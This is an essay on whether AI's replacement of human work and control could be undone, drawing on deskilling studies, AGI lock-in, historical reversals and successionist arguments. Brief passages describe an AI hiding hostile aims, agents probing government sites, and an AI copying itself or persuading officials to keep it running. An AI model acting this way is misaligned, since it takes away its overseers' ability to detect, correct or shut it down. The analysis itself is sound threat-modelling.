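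People could stop a handover at many points, because every election, strike and contract is a chance to keep humans involved. But refusing costs money each time, and a competitor may go ahead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that people may welcome capable AI for its benefits. Societies would then have to manage the risk mostly afterwards, by controlling how AI spreads and making sure that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

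There would be fewer chances to stop a takeover, but a handful of people could act on them. A developer that discovers hostile aims early enough can stop training the model without waiting for an election or a treaty. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...". The pause shows that a company can stop when it sees a problem, but a company might not notice one in an AI that was good at hiding its aims. If such an AI gained control of enough robots and weapons, people might have no way to stop it.

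## What would make the change hard to undo?

People could find it hard to reverse the change even without a hostile AI to stop them. They might have forgotten how to do the work, or need the machines for food and medicine. They might fear a rival country that kept its robots, or live under rulers whom nobody could remove.

### Skills that nobody practises

A trade that stops recruiting dies out as its members retire, but people can start to lose a skill while they are still in the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched the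 AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

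| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four clinics, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

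Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

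The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, by about 8 percentage points on average, but these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than they had before it was introduced. This could be because the extra work lowered detection in every examination, or because the doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss. The doctors' detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become dangerous, hardly changed in number per unaided examination.

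*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether any loss of skill would last. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the clinics took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that chance could easily explain; three of them improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI, then fell back to 36.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no better or worse than the starting one.

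Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and strongest while doctors still use AI for some patients. If so, doctors who gave it up would soon recover. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last stage, and the trial ran for three and a half years, long enough that ordinary practice could have improved doctors' skills and hidden a small loss. Yuichi Mori helped write both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems right.

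The doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, so neither study can show what happens to a skill that nobody has used for twenty years. Skills that have only faded would probably take weeks or months to recover, and a hospital could help doctors recover them by scheduling more unaided work.

It would take much longer to rebuild a trade that had stopped recruiting. Suppose that electricians work for 40 years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that robots then become so good that nobody hires another apprentice. One-fortieth of the original workforce retires each year:

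share of workers left = 1 − (years without recruits ÷ 40)

Half of the electricians are left after 20 years and none after 40. The last chance to rebuild the trade comes sooner, because someone has to teach the newcomers. Suppose the country started with 100,000 electricians and each one who stays another four years can train one apprentice in that time.

| Years without recruits | Electricians left | Electricians four years after training restarts |
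|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75,000 | 130,000 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 30 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| 35 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

After 20 years, a single round of apprenticeships restores most of the workforce. After 35 years, most of the remaining electricians retire before their apprentices are ready, so the trade shrinks despite everyone's efforts to save it.

The example overstates the difficulty in some ways. One instructor can teach a whole class, and retired electricians can come back for a few years. If people gave up the machines by choice, AI could teach them the trade before they switched it off. But the example also understates the difficulty, since electricians who had spent thirty years watching robots work might not have much skill to pass on.

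Governments and employers would have to pay for the training years before it benefited them. If they started within about 20 years, they could probably finish in five or ten years. If they waited 40 years, people would have to relearn the trade from records and by trial and error, which would be slow and, with high-voltage cables, dangerous.

### Machines that people cannot safely switch off

Retraining helps only if people can survive while it goes on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could come to need its machines too much to stop them.

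Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies first give AI their emails and paperwork, then whole projects and departments, and finally supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. Each company needs more AI to keep pace with its competitors' AI, and a manager who insists on understanding every decision falls behind. Eventually, nobody can remove AI from essential services and markets "without risking collapse", and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stage "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to dependence on the power grid, which nobody could shut off without enormous harm.

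Power failures show what can happen when people lose machines they depend on. In August 2003, a blackout left New York City without electricity for about a day. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in the city. Engineers knew how to restart the system and wanted to, but a country that switched off its machines for good could not end the disruption by restarting them.

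Shutting down machines that people depend on could be a disaster even if nobody resisted the shutdown. Some deaths would come sooner than others. Hospitals have generators, but these would run out of fuel if driverless lorries delivered it. Water pumps need power and maintenance. Suppose shops hold three days' food and machines do all the farming, packing and driving. People would then have three days to replace the drivers, but it takes weeks to train someone to drive a lorry.

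A gradual withdrawal would be much safer. People could take back one hospital or one stretch of the grid at a time and keep the machines running elsewhere. The pace would depend partly on training and partly on equipment. Binder expects that once machines do the work, companies will stop making handheld tools and instead make tools that mount directly on robot arms. A returning worker might find a drill with no handle, an excavator with no seat and a factory with no room to walk between the machines. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some transformers in today's power grid can take years to replace. A planned return to human operation could therefore easily take ten or twenty years, although nobody has made a careful estimate.

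Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could stop being isolated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Sharing would also make a shutdown harder. If the hospitals, the railways and the grid all ran on one company's model, and it turned out to be dangerous, the government would have to choose between keeping it and stopping everything at once. If each used a separate model, the government could replace them one by one.

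"Irreversible" is too strong a word for what Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They argue that the consequences of switching off would keep getting worse, but they offer no data on how fast this would happen or when the consequences would become unbearable. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a civilisation can recover without reproducing today's institutions or technologies. A hospital could keep its surgical robots and put people back in charge of deciding which patients they treat. It would still need staff who understood those decisions, but far fewer than it would need to do all the surgery by hand.

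Dependence on robots would make a sudden reversal deadly. A gradual reversal would be expensive, and governments would have to keep funding it through several elections while the operators of each service did most of the work.

### Rivals that keep their robots

A country could have the skills and the patience for a slow reversal and still be afraid to attempt it. Suppose that two countries have equal output, that robots are doubling it every year in both, and that one of them stops expanding for five years. The rival's output doubles five times:

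2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The country that paused ends up with one thirty-second of its rival's output. It doesn't catch up after it restarts, because both countries are then doubling at the same rate. If growth is slower, a pause gives the rival a much smaller lead, as this table shows.

| Length of pause | Rival doubles every year | Every 20 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times | 2.3 times | 2 times |
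| 5 years | 32 times | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 years | 1,024 times | 64 times | 32 times |

The middle column uses Binder's rate for an economy that reinvests half its output.

Returning to human labour would set a country back further than pausing would, because it would also lose the output of the robots it already had. If robots had made both countries ten times as productive, the one that went back would immediately fall tenfold behind the other, and would be 320-fold behind after five years. Spending ten years retraining electricians would then start to look reckless.

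However, the 32-fold figure applies only once the boom is at full speed. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, so a country that paused for the first five years might fall behind by a factor of only two or three, while a later pause would leave it much further behind.

A country can also fall far behind a rival economically and still survive. The American economy is several hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's government survives, partly because it has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could remove that protection, for example by finding submarines that are now hard to detect or by making missile defences that work. Then a country with an economy 32 times smaller than its rival's could be defenceless against it. These technologies are speculative, but a government deciding whether to scrap its robots would have to consider them.

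Such fears might lead officials to accept risks they would otherwise find absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They think leaders in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control if they believed the alternative was defeat.

The obvious solution is for rivals to stop together, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they would, because armed forces want the abilities such an agreement would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Their doubts apply best to software, which a country can develop in secret. Robot factories, mines and power stations are hard to hide from satellites, so countries could check each other's industry more easily than each other's AI research.

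Binder thinks even a joint ban by the United States and China would not be enough. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one. If America banned them, China would gain a far larger industrial base. If both countries banned them, they would still have to stop every other country from importing robots and AI or developing its own. He expects at least one country to give in, because doing so would make it vastly richer within a few years.

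Simple arithmetic seems to support him. If each of 190 countries had only a 2 percent chance of accepting the robots in a given decade, and decided independently, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 98 percent. But countries do not decide independently, because powerful states can threaten weak ones or offer them a share of the benefits. A small country also cannot start an industrial explosion without advanced chips, which today depend on machines from a single Dutch company. So the claim is much more convincing about a ban by one country than about a ban backed by every country that can make the chips.

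That kind of pressure would also work better before the change than after it. Once dozens of countries had robots that could build chip factories, no country could stop the others by refusing to sell them a machine. To reverse the change then, all the major powers would have to act within a few years of one another, and each would have to believe the others were doing the same. Negotiating that could take a decade, during which every government involved would have a reason to keep building.

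### Rulers who would never have to leave

If one government or an alliance of all governments controlled the world, rivalry would no longer be an obstacle to undoing the change. Reversal might then depend on whether anyone could persuade that government or alliance to change course. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

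Institutions change today partly because people do. Founders die, their successors disagree about what the founders meant, and officials get bored or take bribes. An AI need not die, because its owners can copy it exactly. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains how rulers could use this:

1. They write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to want to enforce it.
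2. They give the AGI the power to do so.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or attack can destroy them all.
4. As working AGIs learn and change, they reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goals.

The storage is the least doubtful part. Suppose that each stored digit of an AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, and that a computer compares the copies every year and changes any digit that differs from the majority. With three copies, an error survives only if two copies of the same digit go wrong in the same year, a chance of about three in a trillion. A 10-gigabyte file, the size of the robot model described earlier, has 80 billion digits, so it would pick up a permanent error about once every four years. With five copies, three would have to go wrong in the same year, and a permanent error would appear about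 once in a million years. Each extra pair of copies makes the file last far longer, provided that the copies fail independently. They would not if a war or a computer virus reached all of them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider what could destroy such an institution from outside. Natural disasters would be a small threat if it had copies all over the planet or beyond. Rebels and foreign armies would be a much bigger threat, so the argument works best if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and let it defend itself. Citizens would have little power over it if they no longer supplied its taxes or soldiers.

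A perfect copy of a file does not guarantee constant behaviour, however. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and new experiences can shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the same may be true of AGI, which is why the plan includes going back to the original. But an original from 2040, reloaded a thousand years later, would know nothing about the world it was supposed to judge. It would have to learn from the newer AGIs it was checking, which might mislead it if their goals had drifted.

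Nobody yet knows how to train an AI to have exactly the goals its developers choose, as the incidents of 2026 showed on a small scale. This makes it harder for rulers to preserve their goals, but the same methods could preserve a goal that nobody intended.

History also gives some reason to doubt that an institution could keep its aims fixed for thousands of years, because none has done so. The Catholic Church is among the oldest, and it has changed its teaching on moneylending and religious freedom. Groups split, decay and lose to competitors that adapt faster. The reply is that these groups were all made of mortal people, so they are poor evidence about one made of copies of an AI. That answers the point about decay better than the point about competition, since an institution that refused to change could still lose to a rival that was willing to. The argument for such lasting aims therefore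 holds only if the institution has no serious rivals.

Even if all of this worked, someone would have to choose it. Many rulers would not want to give an army to a machine they could never overrule, and the founders could write a constitution that allowed amendments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen. Forethought thinks lock-in is likely enough to be worth working on now, but says it is not very confident.

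Many dictatorships run into trouble when the dictator dies or the security chiefs fight over who comes next. Machine enforcers that followed written instructions could keep a regime in power through those moments, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. Even if most of the argument that a regime could last millions of years is wrong, a bad government could still do lasting harm by surviving a century longer than it otherwise would.

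Legislators, generals or developers could quickly prevent such an institution by refusing to hand over the weapons. After the handover, undoing it would require an amendment clause, a stronger outside power or a flaw in the machines, and people might have to wait indefinitely for one of these.

### The tests applied to each outcome

Lost skills and dependence mostly increase the effort and resources that reversal would take. Rivalry does too, and it also makes governments unwilling to try. An entrenched institution could block reversal even if people had the will and the resources for it. The table applies the three tests of irreversibility to displacement, disempowerment and extinction. "Evidence" means a relevant observation, and "argument" means everything else, including the calculations.

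| Outcome | Is reversal physically possible? | Could people afford it? | Would anyone able to do it want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes. Evidence for short spells: Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. Argument for trades that nobody has practised for decades. | Probably in the first 20 years, then less and less as workers retire and equipment changes. Argument. | Displaced workers might, but employers who save money might not. Argument. |
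| Disempowerment | Yes, while people can still overrule the machines or stop them. Perhaps not under an institution run by AI. Argument. | A sudden shutdown could kill people. Evidence from blackouts. A country that withdrew alone could fall far behind. Argument. | Those in charge would often benefit from the change, and would fear their rivals. Argument. |
| Extinction | No. Evidence: no extinct species has ever recovered. | No, at any price. Argument, which follows from the first test. | Nobody would be left to want it. True by definition. |

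## Have societies ever gone back after adopting a machine?

No country has yet returned work from robots to people on a large scale, so the closest evidence comes from societies that gave up or lost other machines. Cuba went from tractors back to oxen, Germany closed its nuclear power stations, and many writers believe Japan once gave up guns. In a slightly different case, the American nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a material after the people who knew how had left.

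### Cuba's return to oxen

Cuba mechanised its farms with Soviet help. According to Horizonte Cubano's *An Examination of Cuba’s Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)*, the country had 9,000 tractors in 1960 and 70,000 in 1990, and most of its farm machinery and fertiliser came from the Soviet Union and its allies. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, Cuba ran short of fuel and spare parts.

The government responded by breeding and training oxen. The historian David Edgerton gives the numbers in *The Shock of the Old*, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007) quotes:

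| Year | Oxen in Cuba |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 500,000 |
| 1990 | 163,000 |
| Late 1990s | 380,000 |

Edgerton writes that the oxen replaced 40,000 tractors, which works out at five or six extra oxen per tractor. Six oxen cannot plough as much as a fuelled tractor, so farmers probably had much less pulling power than before.

They could do even this much only because some Cubans still knew how to work with oxen. Farm Radio International's *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen* describes farmers learning to plough from older ones. Tractor numbers had grown fastest between 1965 and 1980, and someone who learned to drive oxen at 20 in 1965 was only 45 when the Soviet supplies stopped. Oxen are castrated bulls, so Cuba could also draw on the cattle it already kept for meat and milk.

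Farm output still fell steeply. The sugar harvest dropped from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to a little over 3 million in 1995. The switch to oxen can't have caused most of the drop, because farms had also lost fertiliser and pesticides, and the sugar mills were short of fuel and parts. Writers still disagree about how well Cuba coped. Supporters of organic farming point to small farmers who grew more food with animals and few chemicals, while critics reply that the country kept importing much of its food.

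Cuba only partly returned to tractors. It imported $11.4 million worth of farm machinery in 2005, and imports then grew, according to Cuba Standard (2017). But in 2008 President Raúl Castro told parliament to "forget about tractors and fuel, even if we had enough". When fuel ran short again in 2019, the farming town of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen and needed more, according to Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019). In May 2026 the head of a state farming group said that farmers were turning to oxen and windmills again. Rice production had fallen to 36 percent of its 2018 level, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026).

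Cuba is good evidence that a country can survive losing a machine it depends on. But Cuban farmers kept using tractors whenever they could get the fuel, so their experience is weak evidence that a country would choose to give one up.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The best-known story of a society deliberately abandoning a machine is in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In Perrin's account, Westerners brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese gunsmiths improved them, and by 1575 guns had beaten swords in battle. He writes that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

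Perrin's explanation was that the samurai, Japan's warrior class, had spent their careers mastering the sword, bow and spear and did not want guns to make those skills worthless. As Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) summarises his account, the rulers made gun-making a government monopoly and kept production very low, and people gradually stopped using guns.

Japanese historians reject this account, according to Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, an article that shares its main title with Perrin's book. Local records show that ordinary villagers owned guns throughout the period:

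| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| The same | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | over 1,000 (warriors had 200) |
| Shiiba mountain, 955 households | 1745 | 436 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

Villagers used the guns to hunt boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops. Local lords kept registers of the weapons, and each village decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted. Villagers and lords seem to have had an unwritten agreement not to shoot at each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals.

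A weaker version of Perrin's claim may still be true. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate, Japan's military government, deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation in the seventeenth century. A complete end to manufacturing is hard to reconcile with the records from Shiiba, where the number of guns grew by a third in 91 years. But the shogunate could still have held back new designs while villagers kept using old ones.

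Japan is therefore a better example of controlling a machine than of giving it up. The control lasted more than two centuries, but for most of that time the country was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. After the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853, Japan's rulers realised that they could not defend the country with old weapons, and they rearmed.

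### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germany closed its nuclear power stations by law while they still worked. Before the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, they supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government then decided to close them all by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension.

Germany could manage the closures mainly because they took 12 years and it had other sources of power. The last three plants supplied only about 5 percent of the country's electricity when they closed, according to *German chancellor* (Zimová, 2026). By then Germany had built many wind turbines and solar panels, and it could burn coal and gas or import electricity from its neighbours.

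Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that closing German nuclear plants after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning more coal and other fossil fuels shortened people's lives. Germany also brought coal plants back into use when Russian gas supplies became uncertain, as Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026) reports. Patrick Graichen, a senior economy ministry official at the time who opposed keeping the reactors, conceded in November 2026 that they could have kept producing electricity fairly cheaply.

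Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. He said that the country did not have enough generating capacity and that acceptable prices would require permanent subsidies, according to *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026), a page from the industry body Foro Nuclear. Still, closing three plants with a 5 percent share can explain only a small part of Germany's high prices, and the loss of Russian gas probably explains much more.

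DW's *Germany won’t return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reported that Merz nevertheless said in March 2026 that rolling back the decision was not possible. Supporters of nuclear power disagree. The industry association KernD has estimated that up to six plants could restart within three to five years, at a cost of €1 billion to €3 billion each, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*. Former plant managers and other experts sent the government a letter with a report claiming that up to 14 reactors could return if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

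Fourteen is a surprisingly high number, since Germany had only 17 reactors in service at the start of 2011 and has been dismantling them since. At Grohnde and Brokdorf, workers flushed the main cooling circuits with acid, which made them permanently unusable, according to Brussels Signal (2025). In October 2025 the energy company RWE blew up both cooling towers at Gundremmingen (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout irreversible but experts disagree*, 2026). KernD's estimate is easier to believe, although its members make nuclear equipment and would profit from a restart.

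The companies that ran the plants show little interest in restarting them. The head of EnBW said reversing the dismantling of its last reactor would take many years and enormous investment, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's former reactor operators lukewarm Merz's nuclear dismantling moratorium idea*. E.ON called a restart "primarily a political question". *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, accepts that a restart within four years might be technically possible but argues it would cost more than it was worth.

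A few German reactors could probably run again, but each month of dismantling raises the cost. German law makes closures hard to reverse because it requires owners to start dismantling as soon as a plant closes. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, told analysts that the American plant at Three Mile Island was easier to bring back because its owner had mothballed it, S&P Global reported.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

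Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed more Fogbank.

By then the agency had few records of how it had made the material, and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, according to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes the agency's plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment meanwhile in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop another material in case these efforts failed.

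The agency carried out all of this late or only in part. The new plant opened about a year behind schedule, which halved the time for practice. Work at the pilot plant stopped when the agency spent the money elsewhere, and resumed in 2004. The agency put off developing an alternative because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems with the latest batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

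GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing an alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant and its staff ready during the delay | $24 million |

That was only about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

The agency denied forgetting the recipe. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had to rebuild production from scratch and that retirements had made this harder. It added that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The Center argued that poor planning had done at least as much damage as the loss of trained staff. GAO's findings support this, since the plant opened a year late and the programme was delayed by almost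 exactly as long.

The agency relearned how to make Fogbank, though the story is often told as one of knowledge lost for good. It began producing the material again in spring 2008, about eight years after it started trying. But this was one material, and the agency had a large budget, a working pilot plant and the help of national laboratories. If a chip factory depends on as much unwritten know-how as Timothy B. Lee suspects, its engineers would have to solve many such problems before they had a working chip.

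### What made it possible to go back

Skills survived best where people kept using them or had stopped only recently. Cuba had middle-aged farmers who had worked with oxen, whereas the NNSA had lost almost all of its Fogbank experts. Germany is in between, because the former managers who want to restart its reactors know how to run them but are retiring, and operators would have to train new staff. Better records would have helped with Fogbank, and robots might leave much better ones, because their cameras and sensors record every movement. But those records would show how a robot does the job, and a person working by hand might need a different method.

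The substitute could be worse than the machine. Oxen are slower than tractors, and coal is dirtier than nuclear power, but oxen kept farms going and coal kept the power grid going. There did have to be enough of the substitute, though. In 2019, Los Palacios had people who could drive oxen but too few oxen.

All four governments still had the power to act. Cuba's could organise a breeding programme, Japan's could regulate guns, and Germany's could order private companies to close their plants. The US government's power did not prevent the Fogbank delay, which GAO attributed in part to the W76 programme manager's lack of authority over construction of the new plant that the programme depended on.

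They also had time to make the change. Germany took 12 years and Cuba most of a decade, and during those years the old machines or imports supplied part of what people needed, so nobody had to replace everything within days.

### How far the comparison holds

None of these machines could act to keep itself running. A tractor stops when it runs out of fuel, and a reactor can't prevent its own closure, though its owner may oppose it. An AI agent with access to the right systems might copy itself elsewhere or persuade officials to leave it running. Unlike with a tractor, a government would have to check that the agent had really stopped, even if it had done neither.

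The machines could not build copies of themselves either. Germany could spend 12 years closing its reactors because nobody was adding new ones. If robots were still building more robots, a withdrawal that slow would work only if the government first stopped the growth.

The most important difference is that none of these machines could replace the people deciding whether to keep them. German politicians argued about nuclear power for decades and could weigh the evidence themselves. Officials who relied on AI to run the economy might also rely on it to estimate the harm from withdrawing it. They would struggle to tell whether the estimate was honest, and they might not be able to enforce a decision the machines opposed.

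Each society also gave up or lost one kind of machine while most of its others kept working. The Fogbank engineers had modern computers and laboratories, and Germany had other power stations. If AI ran the farms, power stations and training colleges, a country that gave up or lost it would have to replace it in all of them at once.

These cases cannot show how often societies manage to go back, because they are famous for having gone back, or for seeming to. Jedlička warns of the same survivorship bias. He writes that societies have often escaped technological traps, but that this does not guarantee they would be as lucky with an AI that could outthink them. Enomoto suggests another source of bias, since Perrin's story may have appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

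The comparison is fairly good for the years when robots are ordinary equipment that people own, repair and can switch off. A hospital that wanted to go back to human nurses would have much the same problems as a Cuban farm, and probably more money to solve them. For a later period, fossil fuels may be a closer match than any of the four cases. They spread through the whole economy, and, as Jedlička points out, their worst effects became clear only once people depended on them. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit the damage, and many have wanted to replace fossil fuels and had some of the technology to do it. More than thirty years later, coal, oil and gas still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy.

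## Why does it matter whether replacement can be undone?

Governments want to phase out fossil fuels because most people agree that they do damage. People agree much less about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans, and some hope that machines will do so permanently. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Permanence would not matter if they are right, but it matters a great deal if they might be wrong, because nobody could correct the mistake.

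### The case for machine successors

Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for accepting replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought culture had become a more important inheritance than genes. Machines could carry on our science and skills without our biology, so he regarded them as humanity's children. He also thought people might join them by having a machine copy their brains piece by piece.

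The strongest part of his argument is that other people will soon replace everyone alive today anyway. Parents generally accept that their children will outlive them, disagree with them and change the world in ways they would not have chosen. It is not obvious why they should not accept the same from machines that had learned everything they knew.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (Overcoming Bias) that AI that learns from human culture is literally a descendant of humans. He reasons that the general theory of natural selection treats DNA as only one way for a thing to produce later things that resemble it. He expects such AI to be an especially worthy descendant. But his criteria for worthiness include doing little harm to one's other descendants, so robots that crowded out human children would do badly by his own standard.

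People also tend to love particular children rather than descendants in general. *Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post, compares machine succession to llamas replacing chimps. The chimps raise the llamas for meat, but the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. A chimp could admire the llamas and still prefer that its own young inherit the Earth.

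Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, thinks that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons:

- No government or organisation can set a single course for humanity.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
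- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Besides these reasons to expect succession, Sutton gives reasons to welcome it. Sutton argues that people have children without understanding how intelligence works, but could understand a mind they had designed and improve it on purpose. Sutton ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life. *The future of AI* (2026), the summary of a talk by Sutton, recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The argument about designed minds fits today's AI rather badly, because developers train large models instead of designing their behaviour, and often cannot explain what the models have learned.

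According to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella as believing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar but now disagrees.

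Faggella's view is easier to appreciate with an example from evolution. If an early fish had kept all its descendants in the water, there would have been no birds, people or music. Humans who insisted on ruling for ever might be making a similar mistake. But this argument supports replacement only by a worthy successor, not by whichever machine arrives first.

Powerful people have argued for years about whether AI should replace humans. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", according to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and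 then hands over to the main software. The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, although Musk did not say in the post what would happen to people afterwards.

Others accept permanent rule by a benevolent AI without liking it. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an unnamed man who works at a big AI laboratory says it is not his preferred outcome, but he sees no other option and fears extinction more. He is only one person, though Teslo says the attitude is common in San Francisco.

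### Would the machines be conscious?

Alexander could side with either Page or Musk, depending on what the machines were like. In his hopeful story, AIs have recognisable dreams, argue about politics, make art that people cannot understand and remember humanity fondly. In his bleak one, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without ever experiencing anything.

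The biggest difference between these stories is whether the machines are conscious, meaning able to have experiences. Unconscious machines could build cities and explore space, but nothing would go well or badly for them. If they replaced all conscious life, the universe might contain nothing of value.

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Some think consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, so a computer running the right program would be conscious. Others think it requires a living body or particular physical activity in a brain. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that AI has nothing like them. But this link may only reflect how brains produce consciousness, and other systems might produce it differently.

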